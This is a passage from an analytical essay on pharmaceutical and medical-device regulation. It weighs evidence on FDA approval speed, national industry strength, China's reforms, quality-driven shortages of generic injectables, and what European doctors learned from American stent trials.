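Large companies also got faster FDA reviews after finishing their trials. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, studied 766 new drugs submitted to the agency between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved over 40 per cent of the applications from companies in the highest sales group and 15 per cent of those from small companies. The expected review time was two years shorter for the largest companies than for the smallest.

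Carpenter and colleagues found no consistent support for many economists' assumption that large companies used political influence to get faster approval. They tested it with data on lobbying, company age and whether each company was American or foreign, but they had lobbying figures only for the late 1990s and had to apply them to earlier years, so the test is weak. Two other factors explained as much as 70 per cent of the advantage. The FDA knew the large companies better because they had submitted more drugs before, and large companies were more often among the first to offer a drug for a disease, when patients were pressing hardest for a treatment. Familiarity alone explained 30 to 55 per cent. A company with 30 earlier submissions could expect approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one.

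Familiarity may sound like a reward for a good safety record, but it needn't be. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, models a regulator that has no bias towards any producer and watches harm build up during a drug's trials:

observed harm = danger × time + random noise

A regulator can only infer how dangerous a drug is from the harm the drug causes. Approval is hard to undo, because withdrawing a dangerous drug doesn't repair the damage to the regulator's reputation. The regulator therefore has reason to wait for more evidence, even after the drug looks good enough to approve, until learning more is worth less than approving sooner.

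Carpenter shows that a large company whose reputation for safety is below the industry average can still get faster approval than a newcomer. Suppose the agency would reject a drug that seriously harms more than 10 patients in 1,000, and that the industry's drugs harm 5 on average. A large company's earlier drugs have all harmed between 5 and 7, slightly worse than average. A newcomer has no record, so its drug might harm 1 patient or 20. The agency approves the large company's drug sooner because waiting longer is unlikely to change that decision, but could well change the decision about the newcomer's drug.

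Faster approval also matters more to a small company, because a delay that a large one can absorb may cripple a start-up with a single product. Market share and experience bring faster approval, which helps a company keep its share. This is closer to reverse causation than to a reward for safety, though a company with a terrible record would presumably lose the benefit.

Researchers disagree about whether large companies kept their advantage after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. The economist Mary Olson found that company characteristics no longer predicted review times after the change. Carpenter and colleagues found almost the same size advantage before and after it. Their result seems more reliable because their sample covers more years and includes drugs that the FDA hadn't approved. Leaving those drugs out roughly halves the estimated effect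 of size. Even their data, however, omit the drugs that companies abandoned before submitting them.

### Thomas on Britain and France

Thomas also argued, in the working paper *Spare the Rod and Spoil the Industry*, that a demanding home market can strengthen a country's whole industry. His main example was Britain, where from 1964 a committee of independent academics expected companies to show in well-controlled trials that new drugs were safe and effective. Companies took part voluntarily until the law became stricter in 1971.

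Thomas reported in 1994, as summarised by Cockburn and colleagues, that the number of new drugs launched in Britain fell sharply after 1971 and several weaker companies left the market. Minor products made for local sale became a smaller share of new drugs, while the strongest companies gradually moved their research towards ambitious drugs that they could sell worldwide. A small improvement on an existing drug might repay the cost of a modest British launch, but was much less likely to repay that of rigorous trials.

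Danzon and Keuffel, citing Thomas (1996), note that France required weaker evidence of efficacy. French companies could therefore keep selling minor products at home, and few of them became important abroad. But in *Price Regulation, Industry Structure and Innovation*, Thomas (1992) attributes their weakness to French price rules, which kept average prices low and favoured weak local companies with imitative products. British price rules, he says, rewarded significant innovation and gave some shelter from foreign competitors. Britain and France differed in both how they approved drugs and how they paid for them, so comparing the two countries can't separate the effects.

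Japan fits his argument about approval rather better. Until 1967 a company could sell a drug there without new trials if another country had approved it and a recognised reference work listed it. Foreign companies couldn't apply for approval. The easiest business for a Japanese company was to license a promising foreign drug, and most did little to compete abroad. But here too, other rules encouraged the same behaviour. Until 1976 Japan granted patents only on processes for making drugs, not on the drugs themselves. It also fixed each drug's price for life, so old drugs probably earned the best margins.

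### Do strict countries have stronger industries?

Comparing more countries gives a better test. Cockburn and colleagues rank countries by how demanding their approval process has been since the early 1960s. *The Impact of Regulatory Stringency on the Foreign Direct Investment* (Ahlering, 2004), a study of drug companies, gives 1999 data on approval times, the number of methods each government used to control prices, and the home countries of the 20 largest companies. The table combines the two sources.

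| Country | Approval standard, historically | Approval time (months) | Price-control methods | Companies in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strictest | 11.7 | 1 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | Strictest | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| Switzerland | Strict | 30 | 3 | 2 |
| Sweden | Strict | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Netherlands | Strict | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Denmark | Strict | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Germany | Looser | 30 | 3 | 3 |
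| France | Much looser | 24 | 5 | 2 |
| Japan | Much looser | 38.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Italy | Much looser | 23 | 7 | 0 |

The strict countries have 14 of the 20 companies, which looks impressive until one removes the United States. The other five strict countries then have five companies and the four looser ones have six. The strict group does better for its size, with nearly three times as many companies per head of population, but Britain and Switzerland account for four of its five. With so few countries, one merger can change the result. (Aventis, which Ahlering counts as French, had just formed from a French company and a German one.)

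Germany doesn't fit Thomas's argument well, because its approval process was looser than the British or American one, yet its companies were among the world's leaders throughout the post-war period. German companies made about 80 per cent of the world's drugs before the First World War, when no country had anything like modern approval rules. They grew out of the synthetic dye industry and worked closely with the world's best university chemists. Swiss companies had similar origins, so Switzerland's later strictness can't explain how they became strong.

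The Netherlands and Denmark both had strict approval rules, but neither had a company in the top 20. Strict approval evidently isn't enough to produce an industry with companies that large, although small countries may need more than good policy to do so.

The number of price control methods predicts success a little better than strictness does. The United States had one, Germany and Switzerland had three each, and Italy had seven. But Britain had as many as France, and Japan had three, the same as Germany. The count also doesn't distinguish mild controls from severe ones.

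Patents and public research are also plausible causes. Italy and Japan did not allow patents on drugs themselves until the late 1970s, so Italian companies tended to look for new ways of making existing drugs. The United States spent far more than other countries on health research. By 1995 the annual budget of its main funder, the National Institutes of Health, was $8.8 billion, roughly what all American drug companies together spent on research. Cockburn and colleagues examined 21 drugs that two industry experts had picked as the most important introduced between 1965 and 1992, and found that companies had developed only five of them with essentially no help from public research.

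Cockburn and colleagues think the 1962 law contributed to American success by discouraging new entrants and imitators, which protected the profits that paid for research. They present it as one of several policies that helped and say that nobody can determine precisely how much each contributed.

The table also shows that a strict system need not be slow. In 1999 the United States and Britain, which historically had the strictest standards, approved drugs much faster than Germany, Japan or Italy. Ahlering compared how 20 companies spread their staff across 19 countries and found no significant link between a country's approval time and the share of their workforce that foreign companies placed there. She treats long approval times as strict regulation, but by that measure Portugal, at 54 months, was the strictest country in her sample and the United States was among the most lenient. Her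 study therefore suggests that slow approval didn't drive investment away, but it provides little information on whether demanding standards of evidence did.

Population size mattered most, and countries with more price controls attracted more staff. Executives explained in interviews that governments offered better prices in return for local factories and laboratories. One said that in France a new factory earned a company an extra 2 per cent of profit, and a research centre an extra 5 per cent. Some also said that a high-quality approval system could attract investment because it gave their products legitimacy. None came closer than this to saying that strict rules bring a benefit, and the regression neither confirms nor rules out such a benefit.

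### Which came first in Britain and America

Godley and colleagues give a rival account of Britain's rise. In 1957 the National Health Service began letting companies charge higher prices for three years on new drugs developed through research in Britain. British companies had been far behind in 1953, when the entire industry spent £2.8 million on research, less than the American company Merck spent alone.

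Research spending by British-owned companies rose from about £2.5 million in 1953 to £5.5 million in 1961, before Britain had strict safety rules. It reached £7.15 million in 1965 and then £24 million in 1970. The first rise can't be an effect of the 1964 rules. The much larger one after 1965 could be, and Godley and colleagues allow for this. The new requirements made research more expensive, so several foreign companies without successful British research cut back or left, while successful companies continued to collect the higher prices. In this account the price scheme paid for the research and the safety rules helped concentrate it in fewer hands. (Many of the spending figures are estimates, and none adjusts for inflation.)

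British laboratories discovered ten of the 35 prescription drugs that sold best worldwide in 1995, more than any other country's. The 1971 law, to which Thomas attributes the industry's shake-out, may have contributed to this success, since British research spending rose by 132 per cent between 1970 and 1982. But British-owned companies had already raised their research spending almost tenfold between 1953 and 1970.

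American companies had also taken the lead before their country passed its strict law. They made 61.1 per cent of the world's new patented drug discoveries between 1941 and 1963. Godley and colleagues trace this to the Second World War, when the government paid companies to mass-produce penicillin and made them share what they learned. Merck had 35 researchers in 1941 and more than 500 in 1945. The companies most active in that programme dominated antibiotics in the 1950s and invested the profits in more research.

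### Europe's lost lead

*Lessons From Europe's Loss of Biopharma Leadership, and Its Attempts to Recover* (Barbosu, Ezell and Serger, 2026) states that European companies produced 65 per cent of the world's new medicines in 1960–65. In the 1970s they introduced 149 new medicines, while American companies introduced 66. By 2004 the United States had 62 per cent of global drug innovation and Europe 18 per cent. The figures for the 1960s and 1970s are hard to reconcile with an American lead in the 1950s and early 1960s, unless that lead collapsed very quickly or the sources count drugs differently.

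If these figures are right, American companies trailed European companies for about three decades under the strict 1962 law and moved ahead only in the 1990s. Because research is slow, a law might take ten or fifteen years to affect which drugs reach the market, but this delay was about twice that long, and much else had changed by then.

Approval standards had also become more alike. Since the 1990s, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan have worked to align their requirements, and a company can now use much of the same evidence in all three. According to Danzon and Keuffel, by 2007 approval rules were no longer a major reason why drugs launched in the United States at a different time than in Britain or Germany. Europe thus lost its lead while the difference in strictness was shrinking, which is evidence against strictness as the main cause.

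Barbosu and colleagues mainly blame European price controls. They work for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes such controls in the United States, and some of their figures seem to conflict. They say that American companies were spending more than three times as much as European ones on research by the late 1990s, but also that the American lead was 15 per cent in 2004. They estimate that price controls lost Europe 1,680 research jobs in one place and 32,000 in another, apparently for the same years. Their general explanation is still plausible, because a company that expects lower prices has less reason to invest, and other economists have found similar effects.

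They add that European regulators were too cautious about new technology, which would make strictness a disadvantage. But they also quote the historian Arthur Daemmrich, who argued that predictable, centralised regulation and "a tight regime of quantified clinical trials" gave American companies an advantage over German ones. Both could be true if companies can cope with a high standard of proof as long as they know the standard in advance and get an answer quickly.

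The American record in the 1990s fits this reading, because the United States moved clearly ahead while its approval system was becoming faster and perhaps slightly less safe. The standard of proof stayed much the same, but new fees paid for more reviewers, and average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Olson estimated that faster review led to 60 to 84 per cent more reports of serious side effects for the drugs the FDA gave priority, though she judged that getting the drugs earlier helped patients far more than the side effects harmed them. The US General Accounting Office, however, found no significant change in how often companies withdrew drugs from the market.

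### China since 2015

China changed its approval system more abruptly than any of the other countries. The government announced a reform in August 2015, and the next month its regulator had a backlog of 22,000 applications. The regulator made companies check the trial data behind 1,622 applications, with inspections to catch fraud. It also hired reviewers, simplified its procedures and gave some drugs priority. *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* reports that these measures had cleared the backlog by the end of 2017. A broader reform followed in October 2017, and China joined the international body that harmonises drug standards the same year (Song, Sang and colleagues, 2019, *China's reform of the regulatory system for medical products and its impact*).

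Chinese drug development rose sharply after the reform. *Impact of China's Drug Regulatory Reforms on the Development of Anti-Tumor Drugs* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that China approved 76 innovative drugs in 2025, meaning compounds that no company had yet sold anywhere. In the same year, foreign and other partners agreed to deals worth more than $130 billion for rights to Chinese innovative drugs, though such totals usually include payments that fall due only if a drug succeeds. In a direct trial, the Chinese drug ivonescimab kept a common form of lung cancer from progressing for significantly longer than pembrolizumab, a leading Western treatment.

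Tang and her co-authors, who work for the Chinese regulator, give its reforms much of the credit. But other policies began earlier, including a national government programme that had funded drug innovation and trial centres since 2008. *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* finds that the number of first-stage human trials grew by an average of 37 per cent a year from 2011 to 2020. That average includes years before and after the reform, so it can't show whether growth sped up after 2015. The backlog suggests that companies were already submitting far more applications than the regulator could handle, though many were probably for copies of existing drugs. *Comparative Assessment of Pivotal Trials Supporting the Indication Approvals*, which covers Chinese cancer drugs, attributes the reform to the backlog and long reviews.

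*Evolution of Early-Phase Anticancer Drug Investigations in China* links the reform to more early trials of cancer drugs and to more drugs with novel targets. It has no comparison group like the one Britain provided for the American studies, and it mentions China's very large number of patients as another reason trials could enrol people quickly.

It is also unclear which part of the reform helped, because at about the same time China became both stricter about honest data and much faster at reviewing it. The median review of a cancer drug now takes 143 working days with priority and 232 without. Regulators also approve some drugs on early evidence, on condition that the company completes a confirmatory trial. By the end of 2025, they had approved 137 uses of drugs against cancer this way. Of these, 36 had gained full approval and 4 had lost approval because the company hadn't finished its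 trial in time.

The data checks may have mattered most for sales abroad, because a foreign company that buys the rights to a drug needs results it can trust. Nobody seems to have tested this. A study could check whether companies whose data passed the 2015 inspections later signed more foreign deals than similar companies that had to withdraw applications. Even Tang and colleagues say that China's notable breakthroughs rely largely on known targets and methods, and they call for more basic research to find new ones.

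## Generic injectable drugs: quality that hospital buyers cannot see

Approval allows a company to sell a drug but gives buyers little information about how carefully the company will make it in later years. This matters a great deal for generic injectables, which are mostly old drugs given by needle or drip in hospitals, including anaesthetics, antibiotics and cancer treatments. Factories have to keep them sterile, which takes specialised equipment and constant maintenance. Some manufacturers do this much more reliably than others, but hospitals can rarely tell which, so a careful manufacturer has trouble charging more for its drugs.

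### How hospitals choose a supplier

American hospitals buy many of their drugs through group purchasing organisations, which pool orders to negotiate discounts. *Drug Shortages* (2019), a report by an FDA task force, states that the four largest organisations had about 90 per cent of the market for medical supplies in 2018. A generic manufacturer therefore depends on a few very large customers. Some of their contracts have a low-price clause, which lets the purchasing organisation leave the contract if another manufacturer offers the same product for less. Penalties for failing to supply are generally weak. The task force concluded that a manufacturer that neglects its factory and then can't deliver may suffer little more than a temporary loss of revenue and reputation.

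Every seller has to follow the FDA's Current Good Manufacturing Practice rules, which set the minimum standard for factories. Inspectors look for violations and don't measure how far a factory exceeds the rules. Buyers usually don't know which factory made a drug, because companies treat that as a trade secret. A purchasing manager therefore sees no difference between two approved versions of a drug except price. Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, wrote in *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality* (2019) that buyers have tight budgets and may simply take the cheapest version.

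Purchasing organisations also bear only a small part of the burden when a drug runs out, and hospitals, insurers and patients bear the rest. The FDA report cites estimates that shortages cost hospitals $359 million a year in labour and $200 million in substitute drugs, and describes both as too low. In one survey, 56 per cent of community hospitals said shortages had made them change or delay treatment between 2015 and 2017.

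So even buyers with perfect information might not pay more for reliability. Suppose a reliable manufacturer spends $1 more per injection and saves the health system an expected $2 in shortage costs. If the buyer bears a quarter of those costs, reliability is worth only 50 cents to it, so it will choose the cheaper supplier.

### Woodcock and Wosinska's argument

In 2011, 251 drugs went into shortage in the United States, and 73 per cent of them were sterile injectables. In *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), Woodcock and Wosinska, from the FDA's drug centre, traced the problem to "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality". Replacing old equipment raises a manufacturer's costs, but buyers can't see the improvement and won't pay for it. Price competition then favours companies that spend as little on quality as inspectors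 will tolerate. Eventually problems become common and serious enough to stop production. This resembles adverse selection, except that quality can fall even if good companies stay in the market, because they can let their own standards slip.

The two officials suggested that the FDA give buyers measures of manufacturing quality, much as cities grade restaurants. According to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*, they accepted that the market would decide how much those measures were worth. Their argument implies that reliable manufacturers should gain sales or raise prices once buyers can identify them.

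The FDA report also summarises research suggesting other causes of shortages. A study by the US health department found that manufacturers rapidly expanded their range and output before shortages peaked in 2011, but didn't add enough capacity, which may have made quality harder to maintain. Yurukoglu and colleagues found that after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, changed how it paid for drugs, shortages rose more among drugs with a higher share of Medicare patients. They suggested that lower payments pushed down manufacturers' prices and gave them less reason to invest. Both explanations could hold whether or not buyers can see quality.

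### What happened to 163 drugs in shortage

FDA economists examined 163 drugs that first went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Injectables made up 63 per cent of them, and the typical drug had been on the market for almost 35 years. Manufacturing or product quality problems preceded 62 per cent of the shortages. Unexpected demand accounted for 12 per cent, natural disasters for 5 and discontinued products for 3. The FDA didn't know the cause of the remaining 18 per cent.

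The task force named three root causes:

1. Manufacturers had too little incentive to make less profitable drugs.
2. The market did not recognise or reward mature quality management, which aims to catch problems before they interrupt production.
3. Logistical and regulatory obstacles made it hard to restore supply after a disruption.

The evidence for the first cause is mixed. The economists compared the shortage drugs with similar drugs that had stayed in supply. Before the shortages, revenue from 86 of the 163 shortage drugs had fallen by 12.9 per cent a year, compared with 3.3 per cent for the similar drugs. Prices of the 86 had fallen by 2.5 per cent a year, while prices of the similar drugs had risen by 2.9 per cent. The other 77 shortage drugs showed no such decline, so falling profits may explain about half of the cases. The economists seem to have sorted the drugs by whether revenue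 and prices were falling. If so, the sorting itself would account for part of the difference.

After the shortages, reliable manufacturers often couldn't, or didn't want to, take over a failed competitor's customers. Prices and competitors' sales normally rise when a supplier fails, but only 18 per cent of the drugs had a price increase of at least 50 per cent that lasted six months. New or existing suppliers replaced at least half of the missing quantity for only 42 per cent of the drugs. On average, three more companies had approval to sell the drug but chose not to. Drug factories typically run at above 80 per cent of capacity, and expanding or modernising one can take more than a year and cost over $100 million.

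Hospitals may also have no other supplier. Conti and Berndt, whom the FDA cites, found that 40 per cent of generic drug markets had a single manufacturer and that the median market had two.

The cancer drug cisplatin shows how scarcity can protect a bad supplier. Schulman and Kellermann described the case in a March 2026 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reprinted in *Poisoned Pills*, Clark-Joseph's (2026) testimony to a Senate committee. Inspectors reported in 2023 that staff at a plant run by the Indian company Intas had poured acid over quality documents. The plant was one of only two suppliers of cisplatin to the United States, and a shortage lasting months followed. Intas had stopped supplying hospitals, so any sales it lost then are little evidence of how they value safety. Schulman and Kellermann add, citing ProPublica, that the FDA has let companies ship scarce drugs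 from factories otherwise banned from exporting to the United States. A company can therefore fall below the minimum standard and still keep American customers if its drug is scarce enough.

Quality problems remain the most common cause of drug shortages. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) attributes 42 per cent of new shortages in 2022–24 to quality problems or manufacturing delays and 32 per cent to higher demand. The FDA grouped the causes differently this time, so the drop from the earlier 62 per cent may not mean that factories improved.

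### Indian factories and reports of harm

By 2018, 63 per cent of the factories making finished medicines for the American market were abroad, and 24 per cent of the total were in India, according to the FDA. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh and colleagues (2025) studied whether the country where a generic is made affects its safety. They included many kinds of generics, not just injectables.

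The researchers first had to identify the factory that made each drug, because the FDA won't disclose it. They extracted factory identifiers from a database of drug labels, then used FDA approval numbers to link each drug to the agency's adverse event database, which contains reports of harm to patients who took the drug. They compared only drugs with the same active ingredient, form and route into the body.

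The study matched 2,443 drugs made in the United States and in emerging economies, according to a release from Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. Indian-made generics had 54 per cent more reports of serious harm, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, than matched US-made drugs, after the researchers adjusted for sales volume and other factors. India made 93 per cent of the emerging-economy drugs and accounted for all of the difference between the emerging-economy and US groups. Drugs that had been on the market for a long time drove the difference. John Gray, one of the researchers, suggests that older drugs face stronger pressure to cut costs, which fits Woodcock and Wosinska's argument.

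*CHEAPER DRUGS AT WHAT COST?*, from Mendoza College of Business, describes an earlier study of 939 recalls by 64 companies, which found that generics with several manufacturers had more recalls. This may also be a sign of cost-cutting, but a drug with more manufacturers has more factories that can fail, so the finding is convincing evidence of cost-cutting only if recalls per manufacturer also rise.

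Noh and colleagues did not test the drugs, and an adverse event report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Ball (2025), responding for the research team in *Prescription for Trouble*, argues that errors in the reports should be random and so shouldn't produce such a strong difference between countries. That assumption is plausible, but it would be wrong if Indian-made versions went more often to sicker patients or to hospitals that report more problems. The study also classifies drugs by where a company finished making them. Many American factories use imported ingredients, which could make the two groups look more alike.

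The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance, which represents 23 large companies, rejected the study. In a statement reported by the Deccan Herald, it argued that adverse event data can't establish causes and don't record how many people took each drug. The first objection is correct, but the second is weaker because the study adjusted for sales. The Alliance also said that regulators from Europe, Britain, Brazil and elsewhere inspect Indian factories, and that low costs come from cheap labour and large plants rather than poor quality. It added that the share of Indian inspections with the FDA's worst outcome fell from 23 per cent in 2014 to 11 per cent in 2024, when the world average was 14 per cent.

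That improvement may be real, but the comparison with other countries is hard to interpret, because the FDA usually gives Indian factories weeks or months of notice before an inspection and American factories little or none. Ball and his colleagues studied a trial of unannounced inspections in India and found that the odds of the worst inspection outcome were nearly 250 per cent higher than when the same factories had advance notice.

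Noh and colleagues didn't track sales, so they can't show that safer factories lost customers to more dangerous ones. Gray also stresses that India has some good manufacturers and the United States has some bad ones. Still, if American factories are safer on average, that has not kept most production in the United States.

### Ratings that buyers have not seen

The 2019 task force recommended rating how well factories manage quality. Companies could choose whether to disclose their rating, and purchasing organisations could demand it in their contracts. Woodcock hoped this would help good manufacturers "obtain sustainable prices as well as grow market share".

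The FDA is still testing the method seven years later. Three assessors spend up to five days on each factory and score it from 1 to 5 in areas such as management's commitment to quality and plans for keeping production going. A factory scores 1 on risk management, for example, if its managers ignore risk in their decisions, and 3 if they consider it systematically in commercial manufacturing.

In 2024 the assessors scored nine volunteer factories, which Twum does not name. One scored between 2.2 and 2.7 in every area and another between 4.4 and 4.9. To join the 2026 round, a factory must have an inspection result that requires no official action. If the same rule applied in 2024, both factories had met the minimum standard, and a buyer who saw only inspection results could not have seen the gap between them. But nine factories are too few to show that high scores predict fewer shortages.

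The scores can't yet affect purchases because each report goes to the factory that was assessed. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) invited applications for a third year, with room for up to nine more volunteers. Industry groups have strongly opposed the scheme and said that manufacturers probably wouldn't take part, according to a research review that Clark-Joseph attached to his testimony. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reports that some also argued that better ways of predicting reliability were emerging. In April 2026, Twum was still justifying the programme by saying that the market does not reward mature quality systems.

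Quality ratings could influence buyers if buyers saw them. Ball and his colleagues showed drug labels to thousands of consumers and pharmacists. When the labels gave only the country of manufacture, people strongly preferred American drugs to Indian and Chinese ones. When the labels also gave a rating out of five stars, people significantly preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American one. But hospital purchasing organisations have budgets to meet, so they may give ratings less weight than people did in the experiment.

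### Testing the drugs themselves

Independent laboratories can buy drugs and analyse them without needing access to the factories. The US military is doing this with Valisure, a testing company that Clark-Joseph co-founded and that would gain business if more buyers wanted tests. The laboratories measure dosage, how quickly pills dissolve, and contaminants such as lead and carcinogens. A panel of experts rates each supplier's version of a drug green, yellow or red. Of the 359 versions it had rated by June 2026, covering 25 drugs, 72 per cent were green and 15 per cent red.

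Schulman and Kellermann's article has detailed results for 13 of the drugs. Hospitals commonly inject four of them: vancomycin, ampicillin, magnesium sulfate and calcium gluconate. Of the 49 ratings for those four, 44 were green (90 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for all 13 drugs) and 4 were red. However, the table doesn't distinguish injections from pills. The listed tests don't include sterility, and they can't predict whether a factory will break down next year. A green rating is therefore useful evidence about the drug in the vial but much weaker evidence about the reliability that Woodcock wanted buyers to see.

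Clark-Joseph says that the tests found no correlation between price and quality. The project summary shows this only for potassium chloride, but cites separate studies of three other drugs or drug classes with similar results. If the pattern holds more widely, buyers are not paying more for cleaner drugs, as one would expect when they can't tell which drugs are cleaner. But the results also count against the most pessimistic version of the theory, in which good products are driven out of the market because buyers can't recognize them. Most of the tested drugs were good, and good ones were available at low prices, so the Indian manufacturers may be right that a cheap drug needn't be a bad one.

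Recalls of blood-pressure pills give some evidence of how removing bad products affects prices. Between 2018 and 2021, several companies recalled pills of one class because they contained carcinogens. Teasdale, Light and Schulman (2022) compared this class with a similar one without such recalls, using data from Medicaid, the public insurer for people with low incomes. (Light is Valisure's chief executive.) Prices rose by 7 per cent in the recalled class and 13 per cent in the other, and prescriptions grew faster in the recalled class. Removing the contaminated pills apparently didn't make the rest more expensive or scarcer. But the comparison covers whole classes of drug, so it can't show whether companies with clean pills took market share from the others. The result may also not apply to injectables, because competitors can't easily make more of them.

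### Buyers who pay for quality

The review attached to Clark-Joseph's testimony describes several American health systems that have stopped treating approved generics as identical. The Cleveland Clinic keeps a list of manufacturers that it won't buy from because its doctors have seen problems in patients. Kaiser Permanente, which has 12.5 million members, requires suppliers of certain generics to send samples from every batch to an independent laboratory. This reportedly costs 1 to 3 per cent of the drug's price. Procurement staff at some large health systems also use the military's ratings to choose suppliers.

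Civica, a non-profit company that supplies its member hospitals, gives high-quality manufacturers long-term contracts at a price they can sustain. This should help with reliability in particular, because a manufacturer with guaranteed sales can invest in its factory without fearing that a competitor will undercut it.

These arrangements have almost certainly moved some purchases, since a manufacturer that refuses the tests Kaiser requires loses a customer with several per cent of the American drug market. But the review gives no figures for how much business any supplier gained or lost, or for whether tested drugs now sell at a premium. It cites research in which health-system buyers said they would pay somewhat more for drugs with better ratings, but stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual purchases.

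There is little sign of a wider change. *Federal policies to address persistent generic drug shortages* (Wosińska and Frank, 2023), which focuses on injectables, still proposed ways to encourage reliable manufacturing. Pharmacy Times' *A Cup of Coffee or Lifesaving Drugs* (2025) again listed missing incentives and quality measures among the causes of injectable shortages.

Military drug purchasing could provide a better test. In June 2026 Clark-Joseph told the Senate committee that a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives planned a bill to make the military consider chemical test results and place of manufacture when it buys drugs. The military health system serves about 9.5 million people, so researchers could use its purchasing records to check whether suppliers with green ratings gain sales and whether they can charge more.

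## Medical devices: early approval in Europe and longer trials in the United States

Cardiologists care much more about which implant they use than purchasing managers care about who made a generic injection. Implants differ in shape, flexibility and coating, and the doctors who fit them follow the trials closely, so they should be the buyers most likely to reward a company for better evidence. Differences in approval rules also provide something close to a natural experiment. For years, a company could sell an implant in Europe after modest testing but needed a much larger trial to sell it in the United States.

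### Two ways to approve an implant

Congress gave the FDA authority over devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive, had injured several thousand women. The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk. Makers of Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, generally only have to register their factories. Class II devices usually need a *510(k) clearance*, which requires the maker to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices, which sustain life or could do serious harm, generally need *premarket approval* based on clinical evidence. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of the FDA process at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for premarket approval.

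Under a 1993 European directive, private organisations called *notified bodies* certified medical devices. National authorities appointed and monitored them, but manufacturers paid their fees and could choose any that covered their type of product. A certificate allowed the manufacturer to apply the CE mark and sell throughout the European Union. For high-risk devices, notified bodies checked safety and basic performance, while the FDA also wanted evidence that the device was effective. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, trace the difference to politics. European governments wanted to remove duplicate national approvals, and they used the same approach for toys and pressure vessels.

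The American system was not uniformly strict. The Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process could not assure safety, and *From Registry to Reality* reports that even for premarket approval, only a minority of manufacturers have to run randomised, blinded trials.

The best-known failure of a notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared, while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. French authorities took PIP's implants off the market in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received them. Longer trials probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the company cheated in the factory and hid the evidence from inspectors, who announced their visits in advance. Surgeons couldn't tell what was inside the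 implants, so PIP saved money for years without losing its customers, and it collapsed only when the fraud came out.

### What European doctors learned from American trials

Grennan and Town studied coronary stents, mesh tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries. They used monthly prices and quantities from 372 American hospitals and 416 hospitals in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain from 2004 to 2013. The table shows their main comparisons.

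| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents with a published trial before launch | 86% | 20% |
| Median number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |
| Median total length of those trials | 28 months | 19 months |
| Average number of stents on the market | 11 | 39 |
| Average number of manufacturers | 4 | 21 |

Every stent that the FDA approved had gone on sale in Europe first. The average gap was 10 months, or 17 for the more advanced stents that release a drug. In an average month, American doctors couldn't obtain 49 per cent of the stents that European doctors were using. The gap was wider for some other devices. In *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014) found that only seven of the 27 CE-marked devices they examined had FDA approval, which had come three to seven years after the CE mark.

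The early European launch let Grennan and Town separate the effect of the American trials from other differences between the two regions. Within Europe, they compared stents whose makers were running trials for the FDA at the time with stents whose makers weren't. Both groups had passed the same European checks. If doctors changed how they used the first group but not the second, the American results were the likely reason.

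Grennan and Town measured how often doctors used each stent relative to the number of patients who had an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries but received no stent. Over two years, this ratio rose about 2.7 times for stents in American trials and about 1.5 times for the other stents. Monthly use of the stents in trials also became much less erratic, as one would expect if doctors were becoming surer of their quality, while use of the others remained nearly as erratic as before.

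Grennan and Town treat the second group's use as flat, which favors their argument. The difference in growth between the two groups falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. But other evidence supports them. They ran the same analysis on the balloons that doctors use to widen arteries, which faced similar rules in both regions, and found no sign of learning. They also describe CoStar, a stent that Johnson & Johnson bought before its main American trial. Early studies were promising, but the full trial found CoStar less effective than existing stents, and its share of the European market fell sharply.

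Doctors seem to have learned almost nothing about the stents from using them. Nobody in Europe systematically recorded which patients received which stent and how they fared, and a single cardiologist sees too few failures to rank the products. In Shapiro's terms, quality would have taken so long to show that a company would have needed a very large price premium to make maintaining a good reputation worthwhile. The trials provided information about quality much sooner.

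### How much of the market lead came from testing

Only 19 per cent of the stent models sold in Europe reached the American market, but those models made up 77 per cent of the stents that European doctors used. This looks like strong evidence that the best-tested products become market leaders.

However, most of the lead existed before the American trials had results. Grennan and Town's estimates imply that in its first month on sale, a typical stent in an American trial had about ten times the use of a typical stent outside one, rising to about 18 times after two years. On a proportional scale, roughly four-fifths of the final gap was there at launch. The stents in American trials were better on average to begin with, and their makers already had sales networks on both sides of the Atlantic. These advantages therefore explain most of the correlation between trials and use, though the trials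 probably added to it.

Some of the early lead might still be a reward for testing, if doctors took the decision to run a large trial as a sign of quality. Grennan and Town checked for this. If doctors were responding only to that decision, the estimates for the weakest stents should have risen while the rest stayed the same. Instead, high and low estimates moved towards the middle about equally, which fits doctors learning from the trial results.

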